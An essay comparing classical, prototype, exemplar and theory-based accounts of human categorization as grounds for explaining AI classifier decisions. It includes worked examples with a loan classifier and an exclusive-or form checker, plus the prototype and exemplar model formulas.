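# Which theory of human categorization should ground human-like explanations of AI decisions

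## The question and the rival theories of categorization

Categorization means treating different things as the same. An animal does it when it recognizes an unfamiliar berry as food, and a person does it when calling both a kitchen seat and an office seat "chairs". In *Categorization*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Lupyan (2026) gives categorization two broad functions, generalization and inference. Someone who categorizes an object as an apple can guess its taste and expect it to bruise when dropped. Psychologists distinguish a category, which is a set of things that someone treats as alike, from a concept, which is the representation, in a mind or in a machine, that determines what belongs to the category.

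Computer programs categorize too. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to give each new photograph a score for each possible class, and it usually chooses the class with the highest score as the label. The numbers inside such a program mean little to most people, so developers often attach an explanation. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a robin "bird" with the explanation "because it has wings". This is a single-feature explanation, which accounts for a decision by naming one feature. Someone who has read it might then have to guess how the same classifier will label a penguin, a bat and an aeroplane.

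The guess depends on what the reader takes "because" to mean, and the same four words allow all of the following readings. A reader who thinks wings make a thing a bird will expect the classifier to label a bat and an aeroplane as birds, but not a penguin whose flippers are out of view. A reader who takes wings as one sign among several, along with feathers, a beak and a small body, will expect it to reject the aeroplane, give the bat a borderline score, and accept the penguin with a lower score than the robin. A reader who thinks the classifier compares the photograph with stored ones will want to know whether its training data included penguins.

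In this guessing task, which researchers call forward simulation, a person looks at an input and predicts the model's output. Oversight requires a person to predict a system's behaviour, notice when it is wrong or right for bad reasons, and intervene, and forward simulation tests only the prediction. A classifier is right for a bad reason if, for example, it identifies the robin only by the branch under the bird's feet. A reader who accepts "wings" as the explanation would not suspect this.

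Explanations that name one feature or a short rule suit a reader who categorizes things by such features. Psychologists have argued for half a century over whether people categorize things this way.

### Definitions, and Wittgenstein's objection

The oldest account, the classical theory, holds that a category has a definition. Plato and Aristotle treated membership as absolute. Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, describe the psychological version as three assumptions. First, a concept is a single summary description of the whole class, with no separate entries for its kinds or individual members. Second, the features in that description are singly necessary, meaning that every member has each of them, and jointly sufficient, meaning that anything with all of them is a member. Third, the definition of a subset includes the defining features of the larger category, so the definition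 of "robin" includes the features that define "bird". Smith and Medin give "animate" and "feathered" as sample defining features of "bird".

Necessity here is stronger than perfect correlation. Smith and Medin ask the reader to suppose that no bachelor happens to wear a wedding band. Lacking a band would then be as common among bachelors as being unmarried, but only being unmarried would make someone a bachelor. A classifier trained only on labelled photographs has only the correlations to learn from.

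The classical theory predicts that a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, and that a bat is not a bird. It allows no exceptions, since a thing that lacks a defining feature is not a member. There should also be no borderline cases, although people may hesitate over some things. *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil animal with feathers and wings but also teeth and a long bony tail, either meets the definition of a bird or doesn't. Smith and Medin offer two explanations for such hesitation that are consistent with the theory. People may have incomplete definitions, or they may have two. For example, a tomato meets the technical definition of a fruit, because it has seeds, and the everyday definition of a vegetable, because of its place in meals.

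Wings are a poor defining feature of birds, since bats and aeroplanes also have them. On the classical theory, "because it has wings" is therefore either a mistake or short for a longer explanation.

Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that a fuller definition always exists. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common, and told readers to look before insisting that there must be something. Solitaire has no competition between players, and ring-around-a-rosy has no winner. Amusement doesn't define games either, since whistling can be amusing without being a game, and professional football may be only work to its players. Wittgenstein found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing". He called this pattern family resemblance, comparing it to the way build, gait, temperament and eye colour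 recur across a family without any one of them appearing in every relative. Fortis, in *Family resemblance and semantics*, traces the idea to Wittgenstein's dissatisfaction with his own earlier attempts to define "proposition" and "language".

Wittgenstein also anticipated the reply that all games have something in common because each has at least one feature from a long list of alternatives. He called this playing with words, and compared it to claiming that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

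Smith and Medin accept that the argument has force but deny that it refutes the classical theory. They point out that claiming "game" has no defining features amounts to claiming that nobody has found them yet, because one good proposal would overturn both claims. They suspect that the search went wrong by concentrating on perceptual features, which help people identify an instance quickly, when the core of a concept may consist of abstract or functional features. This is a fair defense of the classical theory as an account of the mind, but it does little for explanations of AI decisions, because a person trying to predict a classifier cannot use a definition that nobody can state.

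### Monothetic and polythetic categories

Outside psychology, the same contrast is called monothetic versus polythetic classification. Members of a monothetic category all share the same defining feature or features. In a polythetic category, each member has enough features from a list, and no single feature is required. The entry *Monothetic / polythetic classification* traces an early statement of the distinction to Beckner, who in 1959 contrasted the ordinary definition by necessary and sufficient properties with another way of forming a group. In Beckner's alternative, each individual has a large number of the listed properties, each property occurs in a large number of the individuals, and no property occurs in all of them. For example, four animals might each have three of four listed features, with each animal lacking a different one. Any two of them would share two features, but no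 feature would be common to all four.

Biologists had practical reasons to want such groups. Smith and Medin mention *Euglena*, which biologists had not agreed on how to classify because it moves like an animal but makes chlorophyll like a plant. Peter Sneath and Robert Sokal laid out a method called numerical taxonomy in their 1973 book of that name. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath describes it as using clustering algorithms to group organisms by similarity over many equally weighted characters. This avoids the search for an essential character.

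In 1975 the anthropologist Rodney Needham applied the idea to his own discipline, arguing that its basic terms draw poor distinctions because anthropologists wrongly assume that everything a term covers shares a common feature. Barden (1976), in *Discriminating Classes*, agreed with Needham that the term "belief" was of little use, but held that the principle that defines a class need not be a feature of its members, which would leave room for both monothetic and polythetic classes.

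The two main similarity theories disagree about what a person stores in order to use a category. The points above do not settle this, because they concern how a category is built.

### Prototypes and exemplars

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch based a theory of concepts on Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, drawing her evidence largely from everyday words. Wittgenstein had described a network with no privileged centre. Rosch changed this, as Fortis observes, by positing prototypical members and tying them to how well attributes predict one another.

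According to prototype theory, a concept is a summary of the category's central tendency, and people compare new items with that summary. It can be made of the category's most common values or its averages. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, give the example of four lizards whose tails measure 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. The prototype's tail is 3 inches long if it takes the most common value and 4 inches if it takes the average. Using the most common values is more plausible for birds. People see robins as very typical birds because robins are small, fly and sing, as many other birds do, even though, as Lupyan remarks, they are hardly average.

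A thing then counts as a bird to the extent that it resembles the bird prototype more than the prototypes of rival categories. A robin qualifies more clearly than a penguin, which has feathers and a beak but doesn't fly or sing. A bat shares size and flight with the typical bird and fur with the typical mammal, so people who see only its silhouette should make mistakes about it. *Archaeopteryx* is a real borderline case on this theory, because it is about equally similar to two prototypes. Exceptions don't contradict the theory, because it requires no particular feature, but a prototype that summarizes all birds retains almost nothing about one peculiar bird.

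Exemplar theory holds that people store individual members of a category, including unusual ones, and no summary. They classify a new item by its total similarity to the stored members of each category, with close matches counting for much more than distant ones. Someone who has watched penguins at a zoo recognizes the next one as a bird because it looks like those penguins, and its difference from a robin hardly matters. Someone who has never seen a penguin may hesitate. The theory still predicts that robins will seem typical, since they resemble many remembered birds. It also predicts that items similar to remembered members of two categories will be borderline cases.

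Memories of particular cases can affect categorization even when they should not. Goldstone and colleagues report that doctors diagnose a skin disorder more easily when it looks like a case they have seen before, even if the resemblance is in attributes they know to be irrelevant. The obvious objection to exemplar theory is that it requires too much storage, since it is implausible that anyone stores a separate record of every bird they have seen. In later versions of the theory, people store only some exemplars, or parts of them, or blend two that they failed to tell apart.

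In both prototype and exemplar theories, "because it has wings" is only a partial explanation. Wings add to the similarity, but how much they affect the decision depends on the other features present.

### Causal beliefs and multiple systems

Similarity theories take the list of relevant features for granted. Lupyan points out that birds have eyes, feet and skin as well as wings, beaks and feathers, yet only the last three come together in people's minds as "bird". Contrast explains part of this, because wings distinguish birds from most other animals and eyes do not. The theory-based view adds that causal beliefs hold a category together. On this view, wings matter because they enable flight, and a feature with no causal role is incidental. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin gave the standard illustration in 1985. Onlookers may think a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed is drunk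 because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though nobody's concept of drunkenness includes jumping into pools.

Such beliefs can overrule appearances. Goldstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Lance Rips in which people heard about a bird that toxic waste had transformed until it looked like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but still judged it to be a bird. On this view, a penguin is clearly a bird because it descends from birds and its flippers can be explained as wings put to another use. An exception is acceptable when someone can explain it, and *Archaeopteryx* is a borderline case only while its ancestry is in doubt. The theory-based view is the least precise of the accounts, because it yields few predictions until someone specifies what a given person believes. Even its firmest advocates accept that people need similarity as well.

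An AI explanation that cites "wings" may mislead a reader who has a causal theory of birds. The reader will associate wings with flight, bones and ancestry, but the classifier may have learned only an outline.

The multiple-systems view holds that people categorize using more than one kind of representation. Its best-known form is COVIS, which *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) describes as two competing systems. One holds a candidate rule in working memory, tests it and switches to another when it fails. This system quickly learns categories that a simple explicit rule can separate. The other learns slowly, from immediate feedback, to combine features in ways that are hard or impossible to put into words. Ashby and Valentin give the example of radiologists, who need years of training to see whether an X-ray shows a tumour and can only partly describe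 how they do it.

COVIS is a theory of perceptual learning, so it applies only loosely to birds. Roughly, someone relying on the rule "birds have feathers" should treat a penguin as an ordinary member and have trouble with cases that break the rule. An experienced birdwatcher who identifies a distant shape by its overall appearance should be able to handle odd cases but have difficulty explaining how. The theory's predictions about atypical members and borderline cases therefore depend on which system the person is using.

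In *Structure-based dissociations provide agnostic evidence to the multiple systems debate*, Edmunds, Wills and Milton argue that the task biases the usual method of inferring a participant's strategy. When a task is built on rules, the method tends to find that participants used rules, whatever strategy they actually used. They call the evidence for separate systems "at best ambiguous".

This objection does not rule out the weaker claim that people have several strategies, whether or not separate brain systems carry them out. One model that Goldstone and colleagues discuss learns a simple rule and memorizes the occasional exception, such as feathers as the rule and one plucked hen as the exception. They also observe that researchers find rules when they build categories from rules, prototypes when they distort a single pattern to make the members, exemplars when the categories contain exceptions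 that people must memorize, and theories when the participants already know something about the subject. Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people adapt their strategy to the category. If so, no single theory can ground explanations for all classifiers, and the right theory for each one depends partly on the kind of category it sorts.

### Typicality, graded membership and polythetic structure

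Much of the evidence against definitions consists of findings about typicality, which are easy to overinterpret because typicality is distinct from both graded membership and polythetic structure. Typicality is how good an example of its category a thing is. Membership is graded if things can belong to a category to different degrees. A category is polythetic if it doesn't require its members to have any particular feature.

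Birds show the first of these without the others. Nearly everyone agrees that robins and penguins are both birds, and feathers will serve as a common feature. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, writes M for degree of membership, on a scale from 0 to 1, and T for typicality:

M(robin) = M(penguin) = 1, while T(robin) > T(penguin).

Triangles have an exact definition, yet Lupyan reports that people rate a triangle with three unequal sides as less typical than an equilateral one, and are more likely to doubt that it is a "real" triangle. A typicality effect therefore does not prove that a category lacks a definition.

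Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must reflect different psychological processes, since one can vary while the other stays constant. Hampton rejects this inference because both could depend on a single underlying similarity. In his threshold model, typicality (T) keeps rising with similarity, while membership (M) stays near 0, climbs through a borderline region and levels off at 1. Similarly, a teacher can use the same marks to award both grades and a pass or fail. Robins and penguins both count as birds, but robins are more typical, just as two students can both pass with different grades.

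"Tall" shows graded membership without polythetic structure. It depends only on height, but according to the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall. When Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier showed people a picture of several men in 2011, 45% agreed that a man of middling height was both tall and not tall, and 54% agreed that he was neither. Typicality varies too, since a taller man is a better example of a tall man. Hampton's model requires this variation because any difference in similarity large enough to change M also changes T, so graded membership without differences in typicality would count against the model.

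A polythetic category can have a sharp boundary. For example, a club might admit anyone who meets at least three of four conditions. No single condition is required, yet every applicant is either in or out. If all the members meet exactly three conditions, none of them has to be a better example than the rest.

These distinctions affect how to read a classifier's output. A score of 0.6 for "bird" on a photograph of a penguin could mean that the penguin is an atypical but certain member of the category, that its membership is doubtful, or that the training data contained too few penguins. To choose between two classes, someone also has to set a threshold. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on vagueness, where they set it depends partly on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

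### The main kinds of explanation

Developers have several ways to tell a user why a classifier chose "bird", and a mention of wings could appear in most of them.

- A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output, such as "if it has wings and a beak, the label is bird".
- A feature attribution gives each input feature a signed score for its contribution to the decision, perhaps a large positive one for the wings and a small negative one for the background.
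- A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output: "without the beak, the label would have been bat".
- A prototype explanation shows a summary or a highly representative case of the class, for comparison with the input.
- An example-based explanation shows particular cases, often from the training data, that resemble the input or influenced the decision.
- A concept label puts a human word, such as "wing", on a pattern of activity inside the model.

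## What each kind of explanation assumes about its reader

Designers often recommend one of these formats because it is "human-like", a term they use in at least three ways. An explanation may match how people categorize, as when a designer shows a prototype on the theory that people compare things with prototypes. It may match how people explain, by giving the one or two reasons a person would mention in conversation. Or it may faithfully describe what the model does, in a form people can learn from.

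How people categorize, how they explain their categorizations, and what an AI explanation should show them are separate questions, and evidence about one doesn't settle another. A birdwatcher who recognizes a distant cardinal by its overall look may answer "the red beak" when a friend asks how. That answer is evidence of how birdwatchers explain, but not of how they categorize. Similarly, proof that people categorize with prototypes wouldn't establish that an AI explanation should show one. If the classifier works differently, the prototype describes how the reader categorizes better than how the classifier does. A plain instruction to count features might describe the model accurately and be easy to learn, even if nobody naturally sorts or explains things by counting.

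### Attributes, rules and sufficient reasons

Gulshad and Smeulders (2020), in *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples*, appeal most directly to human habit. They write that people explain visual decisions with "redundant, intuitive attributes visible in the image", but cite no study for this. They imagine someone identifying a cardinal by its crested head and red beak. Their system adds slight noise to a photograph until the classifier changes its answer, identifies the attributes that change most, and locates them in the picture with an object detector. They describe this as explaining "in the human style of explanations by singling out specific attributes".

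Searching for the most discriminative attribute doesn't quite match the description of how people explain, because it leaves out additional clues. Someone who mentions both the crest and the beak gives the listener a second clue in case one is out of view, which is useful if the category is polythetic.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a system to write explanations in whole sentences, for example that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. Training rewarded the system for matching people's descriptions of the photograph and for writing sentences from which a second network could identify the species. Hendricks and colleagues point out that a sentence can identify a species even when its parts cannot. "All black with a bright red eye" identifies the bronzed cowbird, but "black" and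 "red eye" are much weaker clues separately. The second network named the right species only 22% of the time, out of 200 species, even from complete sentences written by people, perhaps because a description such as "a white bird with grey wings" fits several.

This training doesn't reward the system for mentioning what the bird classifier used. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish introspection, which reports how a model reached its output, from justification, which relates the output to the visible evidence, and they chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts. The system's sentences mirror how people explain, but a sentence could describe the bird fluently and accurately and still omit the branch under its feet, even if the branch determined the classification.

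Some designers adopt the classical theory outright. Stepanjans and Freitas (2019), in *Identifying and Explaining Discriminative Attributes*, built a program that decides whether a feature distinguishes one word's meaning from another's, as "red" distinguishes apple from banana. They say the task calls for "the necessary and sufficient conditions associated with the definition of a target concept". But being red is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an apple, since some apples are green and tomatoes are also red. "Red" distinguishes apple here only because the alternative is a banana. Their scheme for classifying features partly reflects this, since it includes incidental features and relative ones, such as "tall" for a giraffe compared with an ostrich.

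A minimal sufficient reason is similar to a classical definition but weaker. It is a set of input features that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are, and that would lose the guarantee if any feature were removed from the set. If a classifier labels everything with feathers and a beak "bird", then feathers and beak together are a minimal sufficient reason for the robin's label, and wings are not part of it. Such a reason is faithful to the model by construction, but unlike a definition, it leaves open whether something without those features could also be labeled "bird". A reader who expects categories to have definitions may mistake the reason for one and conclude that anything without feathers and a beak is not a bird. Rules of the form "if it has wings and a beak, the label is bird" can lead readers to the same mistake.

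Psychology offers some support for sufficient reasons. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites work suggesting that people favour causes that are necessary, sufficient or robust. That finding is about which causes people mention when they explain something, and it doesn't show how they categorize.

### Counterfactuals with one or two changes

Designers of counterfactuals generally want as few changes as possible. *FCx* (2026), a recent method, aims for this "to make the explanation more interpretable for the end-user". It measures sparsity by counting the features that differ between the input x and the altered version x′:

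S(x, x′) = Σ 1(xₚ ≠ x′ₚ)

Each term is 1 if feature p has changed and 0 if it hasn't. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) likewise treats altered images as easier to understand when fewer features change.

The reasons for this preference vary, and none is strong. *NICE* (2021) cites research on how much people can take in, which it puts at "five to nine pieces of information at once". That limit would permit a counterfactual with five changes, so it can't be the reason for stopping at one or two. *NICE* also observes that counting the changed features ignores the size of each change, so a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise each count as one.

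Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, prefer to justify counterfactuals with few changes by "constraints on human category learning". They cite experiments in which people learning unfamiliar categories preferred items that differed in a single feature, because this made learning easier, unless they already knew that some features depended on others. They therefore define a good counterfactual as one with no more than two changes. Their example is an app that tells drinkers whether they are over the limit for driving. An 80-kilogram man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is told that he is over. A good counterfactual changes only the time he takes to drink them, to an hour and a half. A bad one describes a woman of the same weight who has eaten a full meal and drunk six and a half units over three hours.

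The second comparison is hard to use, but the inference from category learning to explanation is weaker than it looks. Keane and Smyth themselves say that researchers in explainable AI had not specifically tested the argument for sparsity. People learning a category see many items and learn from each one-feature difference, while the man with the app sees one counterfactual, which tells him about one point on the boundary.

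Real cases rarely supply good counterfactuals, which differ from the case being explained in only one or two features. Keane and Smyth compared cases on opposite sides of each decision in 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features, and most differed in more than five. Treating numbers within 1% of each other as equal produced more good counterfactuals, but they usually remained very rare. A designer who insists on one or two changes will therefore usually have to construct a case that nobody has observed and that may be implausible.

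*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes the case for sparsity as "made on intuition", sometimes with a passing reference to memory research. It also mentions a study in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes well above those with one.

### Selected causes

The paper usually cited in support of short explanations is *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that people rarely expect a complete cause and are good at selecting "one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number of causes". People also want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and this contrast helps determine which causes are worth mentioning.

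This is a claim about how people explain, and Miller confines it mainly to everyday explanations of particular facts, not the general relationships a scientist might want. It doesn't imply that people categorize by one or two features, or that one or two features will let them predict a classifier's next decision. Miller also calls the selection biased. Lai and colleagues illustrate the biases with a fatal car accident. People tend to mention an unexpected lane change and leave out the car's speed of 75 miles per hour because that is normal on a highway, though the speed may have mattered just as much to the outcome. They also give priority to deliberate actions and to things that somebody could have changed.

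Selecting one or two causes works between people because the listener can supply the rest. *Explainable AI* (2017) assumes this, describing listeners as typically able to "fill in" their own causal understanding from those causes. Someone who hears about the lane change already knows about roads, speed and braking. When a classifier's explanation is "wings", the reader's own knowledge of birds is a much less reliable guide to what else affected the decision.

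Selecting causes to suit the listener creates a further difficulty. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) infers from the research on selection that a feature's relevance depends on the recipient's interests and expectations as well as on its statistical weight. Selecting features on this basis is sensible for a patient who wants to know what to do next, but someone checking the model would often benefit more from seeing a heavily weighted feature that nobody expected.

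Lai and colleagues faced this problem when they built a system that predicts which features a reader would consider relevant and prioritizes them. They note that helping the listener find flaws in the explainer "is rarely the focus of human explanations", and that this may put human-like explanation at odds with oversight. Their participants relied less on wrong predictions when they saw selected explanations, so the two don't always conflict. Lai and colleagues also allow for other goals of selection, including one that puts abnormal features first. But a designer has to choose that goal deliberately, because it doesn't follow from how people normally explain things.

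### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who refuse credit to give a short explanation with specific reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the provision that bars lenders from saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

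The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender must disclose the principal reasons. The CFPB sets no fixed number, but says that giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It offers no evidence for the figure of four, which seems to rest on the same intuition as sparse counterfactuals.

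The regulation is stricter about faithfulness than most of the designs above. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so and can't substitute a more natural reason, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.

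Lenders who use scoring systems have some freedom in choosing the reasons they give for a refusal. One method the CFPB accepts is to report the factors on which the refused applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who barely passed. The lender may instead use the average for all applicants.

This part of the regulation has stayed the same through a year of changes to the rest. Amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026 concern discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two organizations sued over those three changes in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew in May 2025,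 one of them about decisions based on complex algorithms. But withdrawing a circular doesn't amend the regulation, so lenders who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons.

### The case for prototypes

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) argues that the field has relied on the wrong formats for explaining decisions about tabular data (rows with named columns, such as loan applications). Feature attribution dominates there, and the paper argues that weighing dozens of separate scores is too much work for a reader without technical training. It recommends adding prototypes.

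For their psychology, they rely mainly on Rosch, and read her as showing that people classify objects by comparing them with a "mental centroid". They also draw on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. They argue that adding up scores requires slow thinking, while people recognize a familiar case quickly. If the model's prototype looks wrong to a reader, that should prompt the reader to think more slowly and critically.

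Even if Karolczak and Stefanowski are right about Rosch, which exemplar theorists would dispute, that would show only that prototypes mirror how people categorize. They say that classifiers typically draw boundaries between classes and that people don't, and they see this gap as a reason to show prototypes. It is also a reason for caution, because a format chosen to suit the reader may misdescribe a model that works differently. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings", and they recommend using prototypes alongside attributions and counterfactuals.

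Karolczak and Stefanowski also use "prototype" somewhat inconsistently, for both complete cases that are central to a class and "prototypical parts", which are groups of features with limits on their values. One such part is "luxury property": at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the centre, and built in 2020 or later. They put most of their hopes in these parts, but as written, this one is a rule with three conditions, and a house of 240 square metres fails it. Unless near misses count as partial matches, the part defines a monothetic category, the kind that Rosch's work was supposed to have displaced. The better argument for such parts is that a reader can hold "luxury property" in memory as one idea instead of three separate features.

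### A classifier that counts to three

To compare the formats exactly, suppose a lender's classifier uses five features, each present or absent: a steady job, savings, a long residence, a clean repayment record and a guarantor. It approves anyone with at least three of them. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, 11100 describes an applicant who has the job, the savings and the residence but neither of the others.

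Of the 2⁵ = 32 possible applicants, ten have exactly three features, five have four, and one has all five, so the classifier accepts 16 and rejects 16. The category is polythetic, with a sharp boundary.

A reader who has learned only a single feature, as in "because of the steady job", might predict yes for everyone with a job and no for everyone else. Among the 16 applicants with a job, the classifier outputs yes for the 11 who have at least two of the other four features (6 + 4 + 1). Among the 16 without a job, it outputs no for 11. The reader is therefore right about 22 of 32 applicants, or 68.75%. Using any of the other four features instead gives the same accuracy, and no single-feature rule does better. No feature is necessary for a yes. For example, the classifier outputs yes for applicant 01110, who has no job.

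**A sufficient reason.** Any three present features guarantee a yes, so there are ten minimal sufficient sets, and a complete rule list would need ten rules with three conditions each. Only one set applies to 11100, but all ten apply to 11111. Suppose a reader sees just one, "job, savings and long residence", and, following the classical theory, takes it for a definition. That reader predicts yes for only the four applicants who have all three features, and wrongly predicts no for the other 12 whom the classifier accepts. Although the explanation is completely accurate, the reader scores 20 out of 32, which is worse than the crude single-feature rule.

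A counterfactual for applicant 11100 needs only one change, because losing any of the three present features turns the yes into a no. Applicant 11111 would have to lose three features, so by Keane and Smyth's standard this applicant has no good counterfactual. The same is true of 00000, and these two applicants are the most typical members of their classes.

**Principal reasons.** The lender refuses applicant 11000. Among applicants who just pass, with exactly three features, six in ten have any given feature. The refused applicant therefore falls 0.6 below the average on each of the three missing features, and the lender would report length of residence, repayment record and lack of a guarantor. All three reasons are accurate, but an applicant who reads them as a list of requirements will try to fix all three, when fixing any one would be enough.

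**Attribution scores.** SHAP, one of the attribution methods that Karolczak and Stefanowski discuss, uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts with all five features hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each step changes the chance of a yes. It treats every combination of values for the hidden features as equally likely (a "uniform background"). A feature's score is its average effect over all possible orders.

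Take the job in 11100. With everything hidden, the chance of a yes is 1/2. If the job comes first, the chance rises to 11/16, a gain of 3/16. If it comes last, two features are already known to be present and two absent, so the job settles the matter and raises the chance from 1/2 to 1. The average gains for the five positions, from first to last, are 3/16, 3/16, 5/24, 1/4 and 1/2, and their mean is 4/15. Each of the three present features gets this score, and each of the two absent ones gets −3/20. The scores account for the whole decision:

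1/2 + 3(4/15) − 2(3/20) = 1

As a summary of this one decision, the scores are hard to fault. They show that all five features counted, three in favour and two against. The trouble begins when a reader uses them to predict another decision. Suppose that the reader gives 4/15 to any present feature and −3/20 to any absent one. For 11000 the sum is

1/2 + 2(4/15) − 3(3/20) = 7/12

which is above one half, so the reader predicts yes, and the classifier says no. The same thing happens with all ten applicants who have exactly two features, and with nobody else. This reader is right about 22 of 32 applicants, the same as someone who looks only at the job. The correct scores for 11000 are different: 3/20 for each present feature and −4/15 for each absent one.

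**Prototypes.** The reader sees 11111 as the typical yes and 00000 as the typical no, and judges each applicant by which is nearer. An applicant with k features differs from 11111 in 5 − k places and from 00000 in k places, so 11111 is nearer whenever k is at least three. This is the same rule the classifier uses, so the reader is right about all 32 applicants. The prototypes also summarize their classes accurately, since each feature is present in 11 of the 16 accepted applicants and only five of the 16 refused ones. But the reader must treat the features as equally important. Someone convinced that a guarantor matters more than savings will still make mistakes.

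Individual examples are riskier here. Five applicants differ from 11100 in one feature, and the classifier rejects three of them. A reader who sees one of these five applicants and assumes that similar applicants get similar decisions is more likely to be wrong than right.

### A classifier that defeats prototypes

Prototypes suit the lender's classifier perfectly, but it is easy to build a classifier they don't suit. Suppose a couple has to sign a form, and a program flags the form when exactly one of them has signed. A form with two signatures is complete, and one with none is still blank. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. If 1 stands for a signature and 0 for a missing one, the program flags 10 and 01 but not 00 or 11.

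In both the yes class and the no class, each signature is present half the time, so each class's average is (1/2, 1/2). The two prototypes are therefore identical, and comparing a new form with them can't show which class it belongs to.

The single-feature rule gets two of the four cases right, which is no better than chance. Attribution scores are confusing as well. When only the husband has signed (10), his signature and the wife's missing one each get +1/4. When both have signed (11), his signature gets −1/4, so the same fact counts for or against a flag depending on whether the wife signed. Counterfactuals are accurate and always need only one change, because adding or removing either signature reverses the answer. But a reader who concludes from one of them that the wife's signature prevents a flag will be wrong about the form that only she has signed.

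Stored examples succeed. With four possible forms, a reader can remember all of them and look up the answer. Exemplar theory gets the same result by adding up similarities. Let each mismatch multiply similarity by s, a number between 0 and 1. The form 10 matches itself perfectly and differs from 01 in two places, which gives the yes class a total of 1 + s². It differs from 00 and 11 in one place each, which gives the no class 2s. The yes class wins by

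1 + s² − 2s = (1 − s)²

which is always above zero, and the other three forms work the same way. The success does depend on having seen the exact case. Without a stored 10, the yes class is left with s², which is smaller than 2s, and the answer comes out wrong. So examples work here by memorization, which is cheap with four forms and would be expensive with four thousand. The short rule "exactly one signature" works too, and takes less remembering.

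The table shows how many inputs a reader would predict correctly from each format if they followed the simple interpretation above without mistakes.

| What the reader uses | At least three of five | Exactly one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-feature rule | 22 of 32 | 2 of 4 |
| One sufficient reason, taken as a definition | 20 of 32 | 3 of 4 |
| Scores from one yes decision, as fixed weights | 22 of 32 | 2 of 4 |
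| Nearest class prototype | 32 of 32 | No answer |
| All cases, stored and looked up | 32 of 32 | 4 of 4 |

The two columns have the same reader and differ only in the classifier. A designer who chose prototypes because people think in prototypes would have succeeded perfectly with the loans and failed with the forms. The best format depends on the structure of the model's category as well as on the reader, and studying human psychology doesn't reveal that structure. Before recruiting participants, a designer can check whether a format suits the model by working out what someone who took the explanation literally would predict and counting how often those predictions match the model's output.

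## Experiments in which people learn categories they are taught

The calculations for the lender and the two-signature form assumed a reader who follows one strategy without mistakes. To find out which strategies people follow, psychologists teach them categories they can't already know. An experimenter invents a set of items, such as dot patterns, cartoon faces or nonsense words, and divides them into categories. The participant sees one item at a time, guesses its category, and learns at once whether the guess was right. After enough rounds, the feedback stops and new items appear among the old ones.

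The new items matter because two theories can make the same predictions about every item a participant has practised but different predictions about one the participant has never seen. The mistakes people make while learning are informative too. The experimenter also knows exactly which members of each category a participant has seen, which is impossible with everyday categories such as birds or furniture.

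### The prototype and exemplar formulas

Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, write both models in the same notation. Let x be the item to classify, and let xⱼ be its value on feature j, which in most of these experiments is either 0 or 1. Let q be whatever the person compares it with. The distance between them is

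d(x, q) = Σ wⱼ |xⱼ − qⱼ|

The sum runs over all the features, and wⱼ is the share of attention that feature j receives. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A second formula turns distance into similarity:

η(x, q) = e^(−c · d(x, q))

An exact match has a similarity of 1. The number c is the person's sensitivity, and the higher it is, the more a single mismatch lowers the similarity.

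The prototype model makes one comparison per category. If q₁ and q₂ are the two prototypes, the probability that the person puts x in category 1 is

P(1 | x) = η(x, q₁) / [η(x, q₁) + η(x, q₂)]

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, the best-known exemplar model, compares x with every stored member instead. Let C₁ and C₂ be the sets of members the person has seen in each category, and let y stand for any one of them. Then

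P(1 | x) = Σ η(x, y) over C₁ / [Σ η(x, y) over C₁ + Σ η(x, y) over C₂]

Researchers often also allow for guessing. If a person guesses on a fraction ε of trials and there are K categories, the predicted probability becomes (1 − ε)P + ε/K.

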